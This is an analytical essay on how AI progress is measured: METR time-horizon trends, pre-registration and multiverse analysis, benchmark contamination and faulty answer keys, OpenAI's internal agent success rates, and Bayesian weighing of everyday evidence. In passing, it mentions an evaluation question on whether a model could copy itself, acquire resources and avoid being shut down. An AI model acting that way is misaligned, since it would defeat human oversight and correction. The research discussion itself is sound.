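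The effects of these choices also multiply. If the believer starts from 270 hours and extends the 89-day trend for a year, the predicted horizon is about 4,600 hours, more than two years of full-time work. If the sceptic starts from 11.3 hours and extends the 196-day trend for a year, the prediction is 41 hours, about one working week. The two predictions differ by a factor of more than 100, even though both use METR's own numbers.

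Both believers in AI progress and sceptics can use emergence to support their case. A believer can cite sudden jumps in scores as a warning that the next model may be surprising, or cite smooth curves as proof that progress is steady and certain to continue. A sceptic can dismiss the jumps as an artefact of harsh scoring, then use the same scoring to show how often models still fail.

A single graph can support several readings. dprkay made the alternative versions of METR's graph of Anthropic's progress out of concern that the original framed the data too strongly. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that the public models alone leave room for the claim that Claude Mythos was a one-off jump and the rate of progress never changed, but that adding the unreleased models rules this out. The choice of which models to include therefore decides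 whether the data show a change in the rate of progress.

Even a sceptic who picks the slowest of METR's trends will find that the time horizon more than triples every year. The choice of trend therefore affects how fast the best models appear to be improving, but they improve under all of them.

### Writing the analysis down first

Medical researchers guard against forking paths by publishing their plan before they collect the data. The plan names the outcome, the participants and the statistical test, and a public registry records its date. If the researchers later depart from the plan, readers can see where.

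An evaluator of AI could do the same. To measure the rate of progress over the coming year, they might commit in advance to testing the best public model from each of four named companies on a fixed date, with the same harness and the same limit on computing power. They would count cheating as failure, fit one slope for all the models, and specify the start date of the trend. They should also state which result would count against their own view, because otherwise they could make almost any outcome fit it.

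A measured trend in AI capability depends partly on the rule for choosing which models to test. METR, for example, warns on its tracker that it may skip some releases because its capacity is limited.

The field already has partial examples of fixing a measure in advance. The 2016 survey fixed 32 tasks years before anyone could attempt most of them, but it didn't specify how to judge them, and readers later argued over what the wording meant. Anthropic's safety policy set its threshold at a doubled pace, but the main estimates of the speed-up range from 1.7 to 1.97, depending on the models and the calculation. When a result is that close to a threshold, committing to the threshold does little good unless the calculation is also fixed in advance.

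A plan can't foresee everything. An evaluator who had promised to accept whatever the checking program accepted would have had to publish a horizon of more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. The sensible course is to publish the planned and amended results side by side, with the reason for the change.

### Running every defensible analysis

If the data already exist, it is too late to plan the analysis in advance, but an analyst can still list each decision and its reasonable options, run every combination and show all the results. Five decisions with two options each give 32 analyses. The conclusion depends little on these choices if 30 of the analyses agree, but heavily if only 17 do.

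One of METR's researchers compared its standard success curve with 11 alternatives, including curves that allow for occasional failures on very easy tasks and methods that assume no particular shape, such as a rolling average. For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Over the whole analysis, most variations lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, and many raised the 80% horizons. The published 50% figure was therefore near the high end of the defensible range, which a plain error bar would not have shown.

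ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied a different input, the human completion times. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact, whereas ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results, using code written almost entirely by AI.

| Change to the human times | Effect on horizons |
|---|---|
| Include their uncertainty | intervals become 14% wider |
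| Take account of failed human attempts | horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Shift all times by as much as people typically differ | horizons change by a factor of 2.3 either way |

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change would turn 131 days into 118 or 144, which is a small difference compared with those between the doubling times calculated from METR's three start dates. Uncertain human timings are therefore a good reason to distrust a statement such as "this model has a 12-hour horizon", but they cast little doubt on the trend.

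One bias remains untested, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test it. If stronger engineers did the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than if the people who did the easy tasks had done them. METR would then be underestimating the horizons of the best models relative to those of earlier models, and true growth would be faster than it reports.

The number of analyses that agree on a conclusion doesn't give the probability that it is correct, because somebody has to decide which analyses are defensible. Adding ten weak variations of a favourite method would make the agreement look stronger than it is. METR's researcher warns that some of the 11 alternatives may contain mistakes. Testing each method on results that were not used to develop it helps to rule some out.

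### Keeping tasks back

Tasks can be withheld from the analyst or from the developers. METR tested its curves the first way. It removed one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the remaining results and measured how well it predicted the missing ones. Leaving out whole families is a stricter test than leaving out single tasks, because results on a task's close relatives would make its result easier to predict. Fithian also tested his horizons on held-out results and found that they predicted those results better than the standard method did.

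Keeping test problems from developers helps prevent models from being trained on them. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new word problems in the style of GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. Several models did clearly worse on the new problems than on the published ones, which suggests they had partly learned the test. The leading models showed little difference. A private test alone gives a less inflated score, but comparing scores on old and new problems of equal difficulty also gives an estimate of how inflated the old score was.

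A private test becomes less secret as it is used. Evaluators usually run a model on its developer's computers, so they lose control of the questions the first time they use them. A benchmark designer can keep several sets of questions secret and use a new one each year, but this is expensive for tasks that take a person days. Outsiders also can't check a private test's questions for mistakes, so they have to trust the people who run it.

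### Letting opponents agree on the test

When two people disagree about AI, each tends to propose a test they expect to win. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted an alternative he called adversarial collaboration. The opponents first write down their predictions. They then look for a test on which the predictions differ, agree on how to run it and who will judge, and publish the result together, whoever is right.

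A bet is a simple form of this. In 2010, Lee bet his friend Ryan Avent about self-driving cars, and he won when the bet came due in March 2026.

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made a broader bet at the end of 2024. They agreed on ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs, and turning published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027. He put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so the bet made sense for him only if he thought success was at least 91% likely. The list has the same weakness as the one from 2016, since some tasks call for books or screenplays good enough to win major prizes, and people can argue indefinitely about whether a work is that good.

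In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together people who were worried about catastrophe from AI and people who were not. Weeks of discussion barely changed either group's views, but the participants identified questions whose answers would change some minds by 2030. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Agreeing in advance on what would count as evidence is a modest result, but it removes most of the opportunity for either side to choose a measure after seeing the results.

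### Extending METR's trend to GPT-6 Astra

METR's three doubling times from January 2026 imply different futures, so later models can test them. At that time the longest horizon in METR's table was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-6 Astra came out 283 days after that model. If horizons double every T days, the prediction for Astra is

320 minutes × 2^(283/T)

| Doubling time (T) | Doublings in 283 days | Predicted horizon |
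|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 1.44 | 14.5 hours |
| 131 days | 2.16 | 24 hours |
| 89 days | 3.18 | 48 hours |

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update in November 2026. Relying on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, Astra's result is closest to the 89-day prediction and implies a doubling time of about 97 days since Opus 4.5.

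This favours the faster trend only slightly. "About a working week" is a rounded figure. If it could be wrong by a factor of two, as was usual for METR's earlier estimates, the true value lies between 20 and 80 hours. That range includes both the 89-day and 131-day predictions, and the 196-day prediction falls only a little below it.

The starting point is also uncertain. At worst, correcting the software mistake that METR fixed in March 2026 would lower the value for Opus 4.5 to 256 minutes and reduce every prediction by a fifth. Choosing the single best model as the starting point may also make the predictions too high, because a record-holder is more likely than other models to have scored well by luck.

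The larger problem is that METR changed the tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described its suite as nearly saturated only a month after METR had enlarged it. Opus 4.5's horizon comes from the old suite and Astra's from the new one, which has longer and more open-ended tasks, so the change may have made the growth look larger or smaller than it was. Running Opus 4.5 on the new suite would show how much the change affected the comparison.

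Waiting for later results will help more than a better reading of this one. If each measurement can be off by a factor of two, two predictions need to be about four times apart before we can tell them apart using a single model. The 89-day and 196-day trends will be that far apart 326 days after Opus 4.5, in October 2026, but the 89-day and 131-day trends won't be until June 2027. Testing several models on one unchanged suite would let us tell the trends apart sooner.

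### How earlier forecasts have fared

Panels of forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected the best score to be about 13% by June 2022, but it was 50%. However, progress was slightly slower than they expected on recognising images altered to mislead the program.

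In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger panel how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts put the probability at 8.6%, and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, put it at 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

Errors in forecasting benchmark scores look worse than they are, because scores rise steeply in the middle of their range. If the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 15 points a year, the best score on a benchmark as discriminating as ARC-AGI can go from 17% to 83% in a single year. A forecast that is off by one year may therefore miss the score by 66 percentage points. Respondents to the 2016 survey instead forecast when AI would be able to do many tasks, and their forecasts for early 2023 were fairly accurate overall.

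A recent case is a cleaner test than Astra's time horizon because the tasks did not change. An earlier project, Think Fast, measured the length of task a model can do without writing out intermediate reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, its median forecast was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra, tested on the same tasks a few months later, probably reached 15 to 40 minutes. The plausible range is wide, from 8 minutes to an hour, because the task suite is almost saturated, but even 8 minutes is above the forecast for 2028.

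Forecasters can also be too bold. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt wrote that he had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 had just reached a little over 2 hours. In 2026 he erred in the other direction. thezvi reports that ryan_greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, well below METR's estimate of about 2 for Anthropic.

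The best-known bold forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. In the thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one commenter noted that the scenario's fastest curve put the 80% horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes. Another pointed out that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, was about 75% in August 2025, compared with the scenario's forecast of 85% by the end of that month.

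Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, so the commenter was right to doubt the prediction of 4 hours for 2025. But Naam, a critic of such forecasts, puts Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours in early 2026. A sceptic can therefore report that the prediction was too high by a factor of about nine at the end of 2025, while a believer can report that it was off by only a few months.

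The later predictions are split in the same way. Naam notes that by November 2026 the original scenario had models completing tasks that take people months, whereas Astra's reported horizon is about a week. But thezvi observes that the doubled pace METR estimates for Anthropic came several months earlier than in the scenario. To grade *AI 2027* fairly, graders would need to list all its dated predictions and, before looking at the outcomes, choose a rule for weighting them.

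The scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, said in November 2026 that the "intelligence explosion" would come in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). His statement adds only weak evidence that the scenario was right. The AI Futures Project was one of several groups and individuals who revised their forecasts in response to METR's report on Anthropic, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Anyone who counts the report and the revised forecasts as separate signs of acceleration is counting the same evidence twice.

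## Checking scores against faulty tests and real work

Fixing an analysis in advance guards against choosing methods that favor a preferred result, but it doesn't help if the answer key is wrong or the questions were in the model's training data. Even a faultless test covers only work that somebody managed to turn into a test. Analysts therefore also need to check the tests for faults and compare scores with how well models do work that people wanted done anyway.

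### Leaked questions and wrong answers

Developers train language models on a large part of the web, which can include the questions and answers of published benchmarks. Researchers call this contamination. A model that has memorised an answer gets credit for the question without having the ability it is meant to test.

Contamination raises scores, but it can make progress look either faster or slower. Suppose an older model can solve 40% of a test without having seen the answers, and a newer one can solve 60%. If only the newer model has memorised a random fifth of the answers, it scores 68%, and the gain appears to be 28 points instead of 20. If both models have memorised that fifth, the older one scores 52%, and the apparent gain shrinks to 16 points. Contamination exaggerates progress mainly when the test came out between the two models' training runs, so that only the newer model could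 have seen it.

Errors in the answer key usually hide progress. Lee reports that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU contain errors, so even a model that answers every question correctly can't score much above 93%. If a model's true error rate on such a test falls from 10% to 1%, its apparent error rate falls only from about 16% to 7%. A tenfold improvement then looks like a twofold one, and models seem to stop improving just below 93%.

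Developers can also tune a model to the style of popular tests, even if no questions have leaked. Some Google employees doubted that the test results of the company's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, matched its practical abilities, especially in programming, according to *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, a Czech article from iDNES.cz based on a Bloomberg report. These anonymous doubts are weak evidence, but audits of the tests have found many faults.

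### Three audits

SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model has to change the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* reports that agents' scores rose from 60% to near 100% in one year.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of the code and rejected other correct solutions. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features the problem description didn't mention.

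The 59.4% figure covers only problems that a strong model had struggled with, where faults are more common. It corresponds to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full benchmark. A model with no information about the hidden tests is therefore unlikely to score much above 84%. Getting close to 100% takes luck, good guesses about a project's coding style, or memory of the original solution. OpenAI found signs of such memory in its own models and in those of Anthropic and Google, which could reproduce details of some of the original fixes. Gains above about 84% are thus poor evidence of better programming, though earlier gains are less suspect.

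The hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified reject some good solutions, but they can also be too lenient. In March 2026 METR reported on a study in which maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed AI-written solutions that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have refused to merge roughly half of them, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in such decisions.

The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath had faults on a similar scale. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50. Where the old answer key was wrong, correct answers were marked wrong, which penalised the strongest models most. If scores from the two versions are combined into one series, some of the apparent progress will come from the corrections.

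METR repaired its own task suite while enlarging it in January 2026. It removed 15 tasks and updated 53 others, revising its estimate of how long 26 of them take a human. Most models' new time horizons stayed within their earlier confidence intervals and the trend changed only slightly, so the tasks METR repaired had not caused the growth in time horizons.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

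OpenAI's researchers give AI agents real work every day, such as finding bugs and monitoring training runs. In September 2026 OpenAI published its first analysis of how often the agents succeed. The analysis used an AI classifier to judge outcomes, grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people often had to help. They intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A second report, published on 18 November, gives rates for work that agents finished on their own.

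| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also vary widely by type of work. The table below combines figures from OpenAI with others reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broad categories, and the other rows are narrower.

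| Kind of work | Success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Code for running and serving models | 25% |

Even within one company, and mostly within one profession, the agents are three times as likely to succeed at some kinds of work as at others. Part of this difference may come from task length, since watching a training run and writing serving software may take different amounts of time.

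OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If half the tasks were monitoring and half were serving code, the overall success rate would be 52%. If monitoring made up 70% of the tasks instead, the rate would be 63%, with no change in the agents.

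OpenAI's September report gives some sign of such a shift. It describes notable increases in the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the table. But it also describes researchers handing over longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the success rate unless the agents improved. The published figures don't show which effect was larger. A change in the mix of tasks could easily account for a few points, but it would have to be drastic to double the success rate in one length band and nearly triple it in the other.

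### Sixteen minutes and nine minutes

Naam uses these data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to estimate that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about 9 minutes at Google, which published a similar chart for a single period with Gemini 4 Argon. He compares these estimates with the horizons predicted from ECI scores, which are roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times as long).

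Some of this gap arises because METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a task's length as the time taken by a person who knows the field but not the particular project. On problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A job that an OpenAI engineer finishes in one hour might therefore count as ten hours on METR's scale.

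Naam acknowledges a difference of up to ten times and replies that his gaps are larger. Dividing his factors of 33 and 41 by ten would leave about 3 and 4, which are still too large to ignore. The full correction is justified only if the companies' time estimates refer to their own experienced staff. If an estimate is already for an outsider, the correction should be smaller.

How each side selected tasks explains more of the difference. METR's tasks are self-contained, but a researcher's request may be vague, depend on last week's meeting or turn out to be impossible. Naam's adjustment allows for ambiguous and unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools. This raises the OpenAI figure, which works against his own argument.

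The size of such an adjustment depends a lot on the share of bad requests. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent that succeeds at 80% of the possible ones has a measured success rate of 72%. If 20% are impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 80%, and the unadjusted horizon would barely measure ability. Naam finds that the uncertainty changes none of his main conclusions much. That is believable for the level of the horizon, since even doubling the 16 minutes would leave a 16-fold gap.

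He also claims that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predict. This claim is more fragile, because four months is a short time and the result may depend on the choice of 80%. A rough calculation shows why the choice may matter. It treats the two length bands in OpenAI's November report as tasks of 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, and draws METR's logistic curve through the two success rates for each month.

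| Horizon from the fitted curve | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same four success rates give fast growth at 50% and slow growth at 80%. The five-month doubling time at 50% is close to the recent benchmark trend of about four months. Success rates rose proportionally more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success against task length and slowed growth at 80%.

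This calculation can't replace Naam's, because it extends the curve well below two hours to find the 80% horizons and includes no adjustment. The match with his 16 minutes is therefore a coincidence. But the calculation shows that slow growth at 80% is compatible with rapid growth in the length of task that agents can sometimes do. The 80% figure matters more to an employer who can't check the results. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take considerable effort to correct.

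Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) supports caution about usefulness. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some components are becoming automated. End-to-end acceleration is a demanding standard because a project's slowest steps limit how much it can speed up, so agents could become much better at coding without meeting it.

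### Paid work outside AI companies

Researchers at AI companies are unusual users who do unusual work. In 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark that tests AI on tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing and real estate sales. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which take a person about seven hours on average. Other professionals compare the AI's output with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

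GPT-5's output was as good as or better than the expert's in 38.8% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. This is a large gain in seven months on tasks that are much more like office work than exam questions are. But OpenAI designed the benchmark and tested its own models on it. Each task also comes with full instructions and the necessary files, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can find out what a client wants.

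The Remote Labor Index, published in October 2025 by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, gives a much lower estimate of AI capability. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including architectural drawings, video animation, product designs and games. Half of the projects took the freelancers more than 11.5 hours. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the human's. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%.

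The same model succeeded at 38.8% of the tasks in GDPval and 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The Remote Labor Index's longer projects explain part of the difference, but the kind of output probably matters more. GDPval asks mainly for documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many of the freelance projects require a model to produce and inspect images, sound or three-dimensional designs. A claim that AI can do a certain percentage of paid work means little without a list of the work tested.

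In most jobs, tasks also depend on one another. Epoch AI gives the example of email, which most people can write in minutes and language models can write in seconds. A reply to a job offer depends on whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free, and a follow-up depends on what two people said in a conversation the model has no record of. A model may therefore write excellent emails and still be unable to take over someone's correspondence. As long as agents lack the context that employees pick up at work, this is one reason to expect scores on self-contained tasks to stay ahead of automation.

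### Revenue and adoption

Revenue is an attractive measure because customers choose the tasks and lose money if the results are useless. People who keep paying after the novelty wears off presumably get something from the product. But revenue is price times quantity, and both can change for reasons unrelated to what a model can do. If a developer doubles its customers by halving its price, its revenue stays the same, even if it has also released a much better model.

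Adoption can also jump without a matching jump in capability. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within about two months of its release in November 2022. Its model was only a modest advance on ones that software developers could already pay to use, but the chat window was free and easy to use. Conversely, a capable model may spread slowly because firms first have to reorganise work, train staff or satisfy regulators.

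OpenAI's internal figures show that use of agents can grow much faster than their ability. At the prices OpenAI charges outsiders, the median researcher used a little over $600 of agent time a day in mid-August 2026 and $2,400 in October. Use quadrupled in about two months, while the success rate on tasks of two to four hours took seven months to double. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2* (2026) points out that time spent running agents measures activity and gives little information about the quality of the results.

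Surveys of how much people value the agents give similar results to data on how much they use them. In a survey of 101 members of OpenAI's research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's members to keep the best coding agents for three months. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024. But none of them had to make the trade, and they work for the company that makes the agents. A METR trial also found that developers misjudged how AI had affected their own speed. The answers are evidence of enthusiasm, and probably of real usefulness, but they don't measure how much more capable the agents have become.

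Revenue and adoption are even weaker measures of generality. A company's revenue could grow tenfold mostly from one skill, such as writing software, while its models remained poor at everything else. To judge generality, an analyst would need to know which tasks customers pay for and how often the results satisfy them.

### Inflated levels and real growth

A benchmark can overstate how much AI systems are worth to an employer and still measure fairly well how fast they are improving. If the horizon on real work were always one thirtieth of the benchmark horizon, both would double at the same rate. Real work would lag by about five doublings, or 20 months at the recent pace of one every four months. For this reason, Epoch AI puts more weight on METR's doubling time than on the horizons themselves.

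Strong evidence from several sources shows that benchmark scores overstate how useful AI is. Maintainers would reject many solutions that pass the tests, agents at OpenAI fail more than half of the delegated tasks that take a person two to four hours, and freelance clients would have turned down nearly all the work of the best agents of 2025. A horizon of 12 hours therefore doesn't mean that a model can do a day and a half of someone's job.

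The evidence that the growth itself is unreal is much weaker. Wrong answer keys mostly hide progress at the top of the scale. Contamination can exaggerate progress, but a model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published new mathematical results from an internal model, many with proofs that a computer can check. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Such mistakes show that the results need careful checking, but they don't suggest that the other results came from leaked answers.

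Success on work that nobody designed as a test has also risen. It doubled in the shorter of OpenAI's two task-length bands and nearly tripled in the longer one. GDPval scores more than doubled. OpenAI has a commercial interest in both findings. OpenAI's version of the ECI rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14, according to the Russian article on OpenAI's report. The similar figures support Epoch AI's arithmetic but add little evidence about real work, because both come from benchmarks.

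It is still unclear whether AI is improving as fast on real work as on benchmarks. If benchmark horizons double every four months, the rough calculation from OpenAI's data implies that the gap between benchmarks and real work widened between March and October by about a quarter at 50% success and by a factor of 2.6 at 80%. Naam may be right that reliability is falling behind, though the data don't support treating all the growth as an artefact. OpenAI could test this directly by saving a few hundred requests from one month, with the files its researchers had at the time, and giving them to every later model.

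## Adding up many small observations

Many people think that AI has become more general because of their own experience with it, without ever having looked at a capability index. They have asked a chatbot to repair a spreadsheet, explain a clause in a lease, plan a week of meals and translate a message from a relative, and most of it worked. No single result proves much, but after a few hundred of them people feel sure. Sometimes that confidence is justified, and the probability rules for combining weak evidence show when.

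### Odds and the weight of evidence

The calculation starts from prior odds, which express how probable a hypothesis is compared with its rival before the new evidence comes in. Each observation then has a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable it is if the hypothesis is true than if the rival is. Bayes' rule combines them:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning, gives the example of Molly, who may be cheating. She wears a watch, which is consistent with cheating. But she is equally likely to wear one if she isn't cheating, so the watch has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way.

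When observations are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. The statistician I. J. Good, who worked on German naval codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, preferred to add the logarithms of these ratios, which he called weights of evidence. Turing measured them in bans and decibans. A ban is a factor of ten, and a deciban is a tenth of a ban, or a factor of about 1.26. Good thought a deciban was roughly the smallest change in evidence that a person can notice.

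The codebreakers' work shows that adding up weak evidence can be sound. To test whether two messages came from the same stretch of the cipher machine's sequence, they laid one over the other and counted repeats, the places where both had the same letter. Repeats occur at about one place in 17 if the overlap is right and one in 26 if it is wrong, so each repeat has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Each place without a repeat has a ratio of 0.98, which counts slightly against the overlap. If 100 places contain eight repeats, the repeats alone multiply the odds by 30, but the other 92 places bring that down to about 4.

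Turing's group knew these probabilities from counting letters in German messages. Nobody has such counts for a chatbot that plans a week of meals, so the likelihood ratios have to be judged.

### What one encounter can settle

A single observation can be overwhelming evidence. In *Strong Evidence is Common* (2021), Mark Xu gives the example of telling someone his name. The odds that a stranger had that name were at most 1 to 1,000,000. After hearing it, the listener would probably have bet at 20 to 1 that the name on his driving licence was "Mark Xu". Hearing the name therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 20,000,000, or roughly 24 bits (doublings of the odds). Xu makes the same point about reading in an encyclopedia that a city is a country's capital.

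The strength of an observation as evidence depends on which two hypotheses are being compared. *Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody reply, describes someone who asks the writer whether he is evil and hears "no". The answer shifts the odds by less than a factor of two, because evil people would say it too. One commenter points out that the same "no" is fairly strong evidence that the speaker knows English.

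One afternoon with a chatbot is enough to show that it can do more kinds of task than AlphaGo could in 2016. AlphaGo could not explain a lease, so a few sensible answers about leases, soup and tax establish the difference. No plausible correction to how the observations are added up would reverse this conclusion.

It is much harder to tell general ability from a very large collection of memorised skills. A system with general ability can cope with kinds of task its training did not cover, while one that relies on memorised skills does well only where one of them fits the task. Both would answer common questions fluently, so most everyday encounters are only weak evidence of which kind a system is.

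### Twenty observations, or three

Suppose a sceptic puts the odds that a system has general ability at 1 to 100, then sees 20 successes, each 1.5 times more likely if the system has general ability than if it has memorised many narrow skills. If the successes are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. The odds rise to about 33 to 1, a probability of 97%. In Good's decibans, the sceptic starts at −20, adds 1.76 for each success and ends at about +15.

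Independence is a strong assumption. The successes may all come from one model and one user, who tends to ask for the same kind of help and judges all the answers. Statisticians who run surveys have a formula for this problem, because neighbours tend to give similar answers. If every pair among n observations has correlation ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 observations and a correlation of 0.3, that is 20 / 6.7, or about three.

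| Correlation between observations | Worth how many independent ones | Combined likelihood ratio | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 3,300 | 33 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 10.3 | 64 | 1 to 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 16 | 1 to 6 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 1 to 30 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 to 67 |

Even a correlation of 0.05, too small to notice in daily use, takes the sceptic from near certainty to below even odds. More encounters of the same kind add little evidence. At a correlation of 0.3, under the formula, any number of encounters is equivalent to at most 3.3 independent observations, so a million successes would still leave the odds at about 1 to 26.

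The formula assumes that all observations are equally informative and all pairs are equally correlated. Correlation here means what remains once we fix which hypothesis is true. Two successes are dependent in this sense if they go together because both tasks were on the same website, but not if they go together only because the system has general ability.

The formula gives the average weight of evidence exactly for bell-curve measurements with equal spread, but only approximately for results that are simply success or failure. Suppose a system with general ability succeeds 60% of the time and its rival 40%, and the results follow the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model of correlated successes, with a correlation of 0.3. The first success multiplies the odds by 1.5, the second by 1.24 and the tenth by only 1.05. All 20 together multiply them by 4.8, which leaves the sceptic at 1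 to 21 instead of the 1 to 30 given by the formula. The details of the dependence matter, but much less than whether the analyst allows for it at all.

Successes in several areas are stronger evidence than the same number of successes in one. If the 20 successes came from four unrelated areas, with five in each and a correlation of 0.3 only within an area, they would be worth about nine independent observations and would raise the odds to 1 to 2.5. Someone who has watched a system help with knitting patterns, tax forms, chess and a sick dog therefore has better evidence than someone who has watched it write 20 good emails.

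The factor of 1.5 needs as much scrutiny as the correlation. If each success is only 1.2 times likelier under general ability, 20 independent successes multiply the odds by 38 instead of 3,300, and few people could say which factor is right for a task like writing a meal plan. The calculation also compares only two hypotheses. A real system may have both some ability that carries over to new tasks and many memorised answers, so the odds can favour the hypothesis that is closer to the truth even if it is wrong.

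### Familiar tasks and altered ones

An observation supports general ability only if it would be less likely under the rival hypothesis. Most impressive demonstrations on familiar material therefore don't count as support, since a system that has memorised a famous riddle will solve it as reliably as one that reasons it through. A much better test changes a detail so that the memorised answer is wrong. The percentages below are invented, but anyone who draws a conclusion from such observations is implicitly using numbers like them.

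| Observation | Probability if ability is general | Probability if skills are memorised | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a famous riddle | 95% | 95% | 1.0 |
| Solves it after a change that reverses the answer | 80% | 30% | 2.7 |
| Fails after that change | 20% | 70% | 0.29 |
| Miscounts the letters in a word when answering at once | 40% | 50% | 0.8 |
| Miscounts them after spelling the word out | 5% | 25% | 0.2 |

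The psychologist Tomer Ullman made changes of this kind in 2023. GPT-3.5 had done well on a classic test in which a character finds a bag that is labelled "chocolate" but contains popcorn, and the model has to say what she believes is inside before she opens it. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still answered that she believed it held chocolate, although she could see the popcorn. This counted against the view that GPT-3.5 worked out what people know, because a model relying on a memorised pattern would make exactly that mistake.

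The same rule applies to failures as to successes. Sceptics often point out that language models have miscounted the letters in ordinary words. Even a model with broad abilities might make this mistake, because it takes in text as tokens rather than individual letters, so the miscount is only weak evidence against general ability, with a likelihood ratio not far below 1. If the model first spells the word out with a space between the letters, tokens no longer explain a miscount, and the error becomes fairly strong evidence against general ability.

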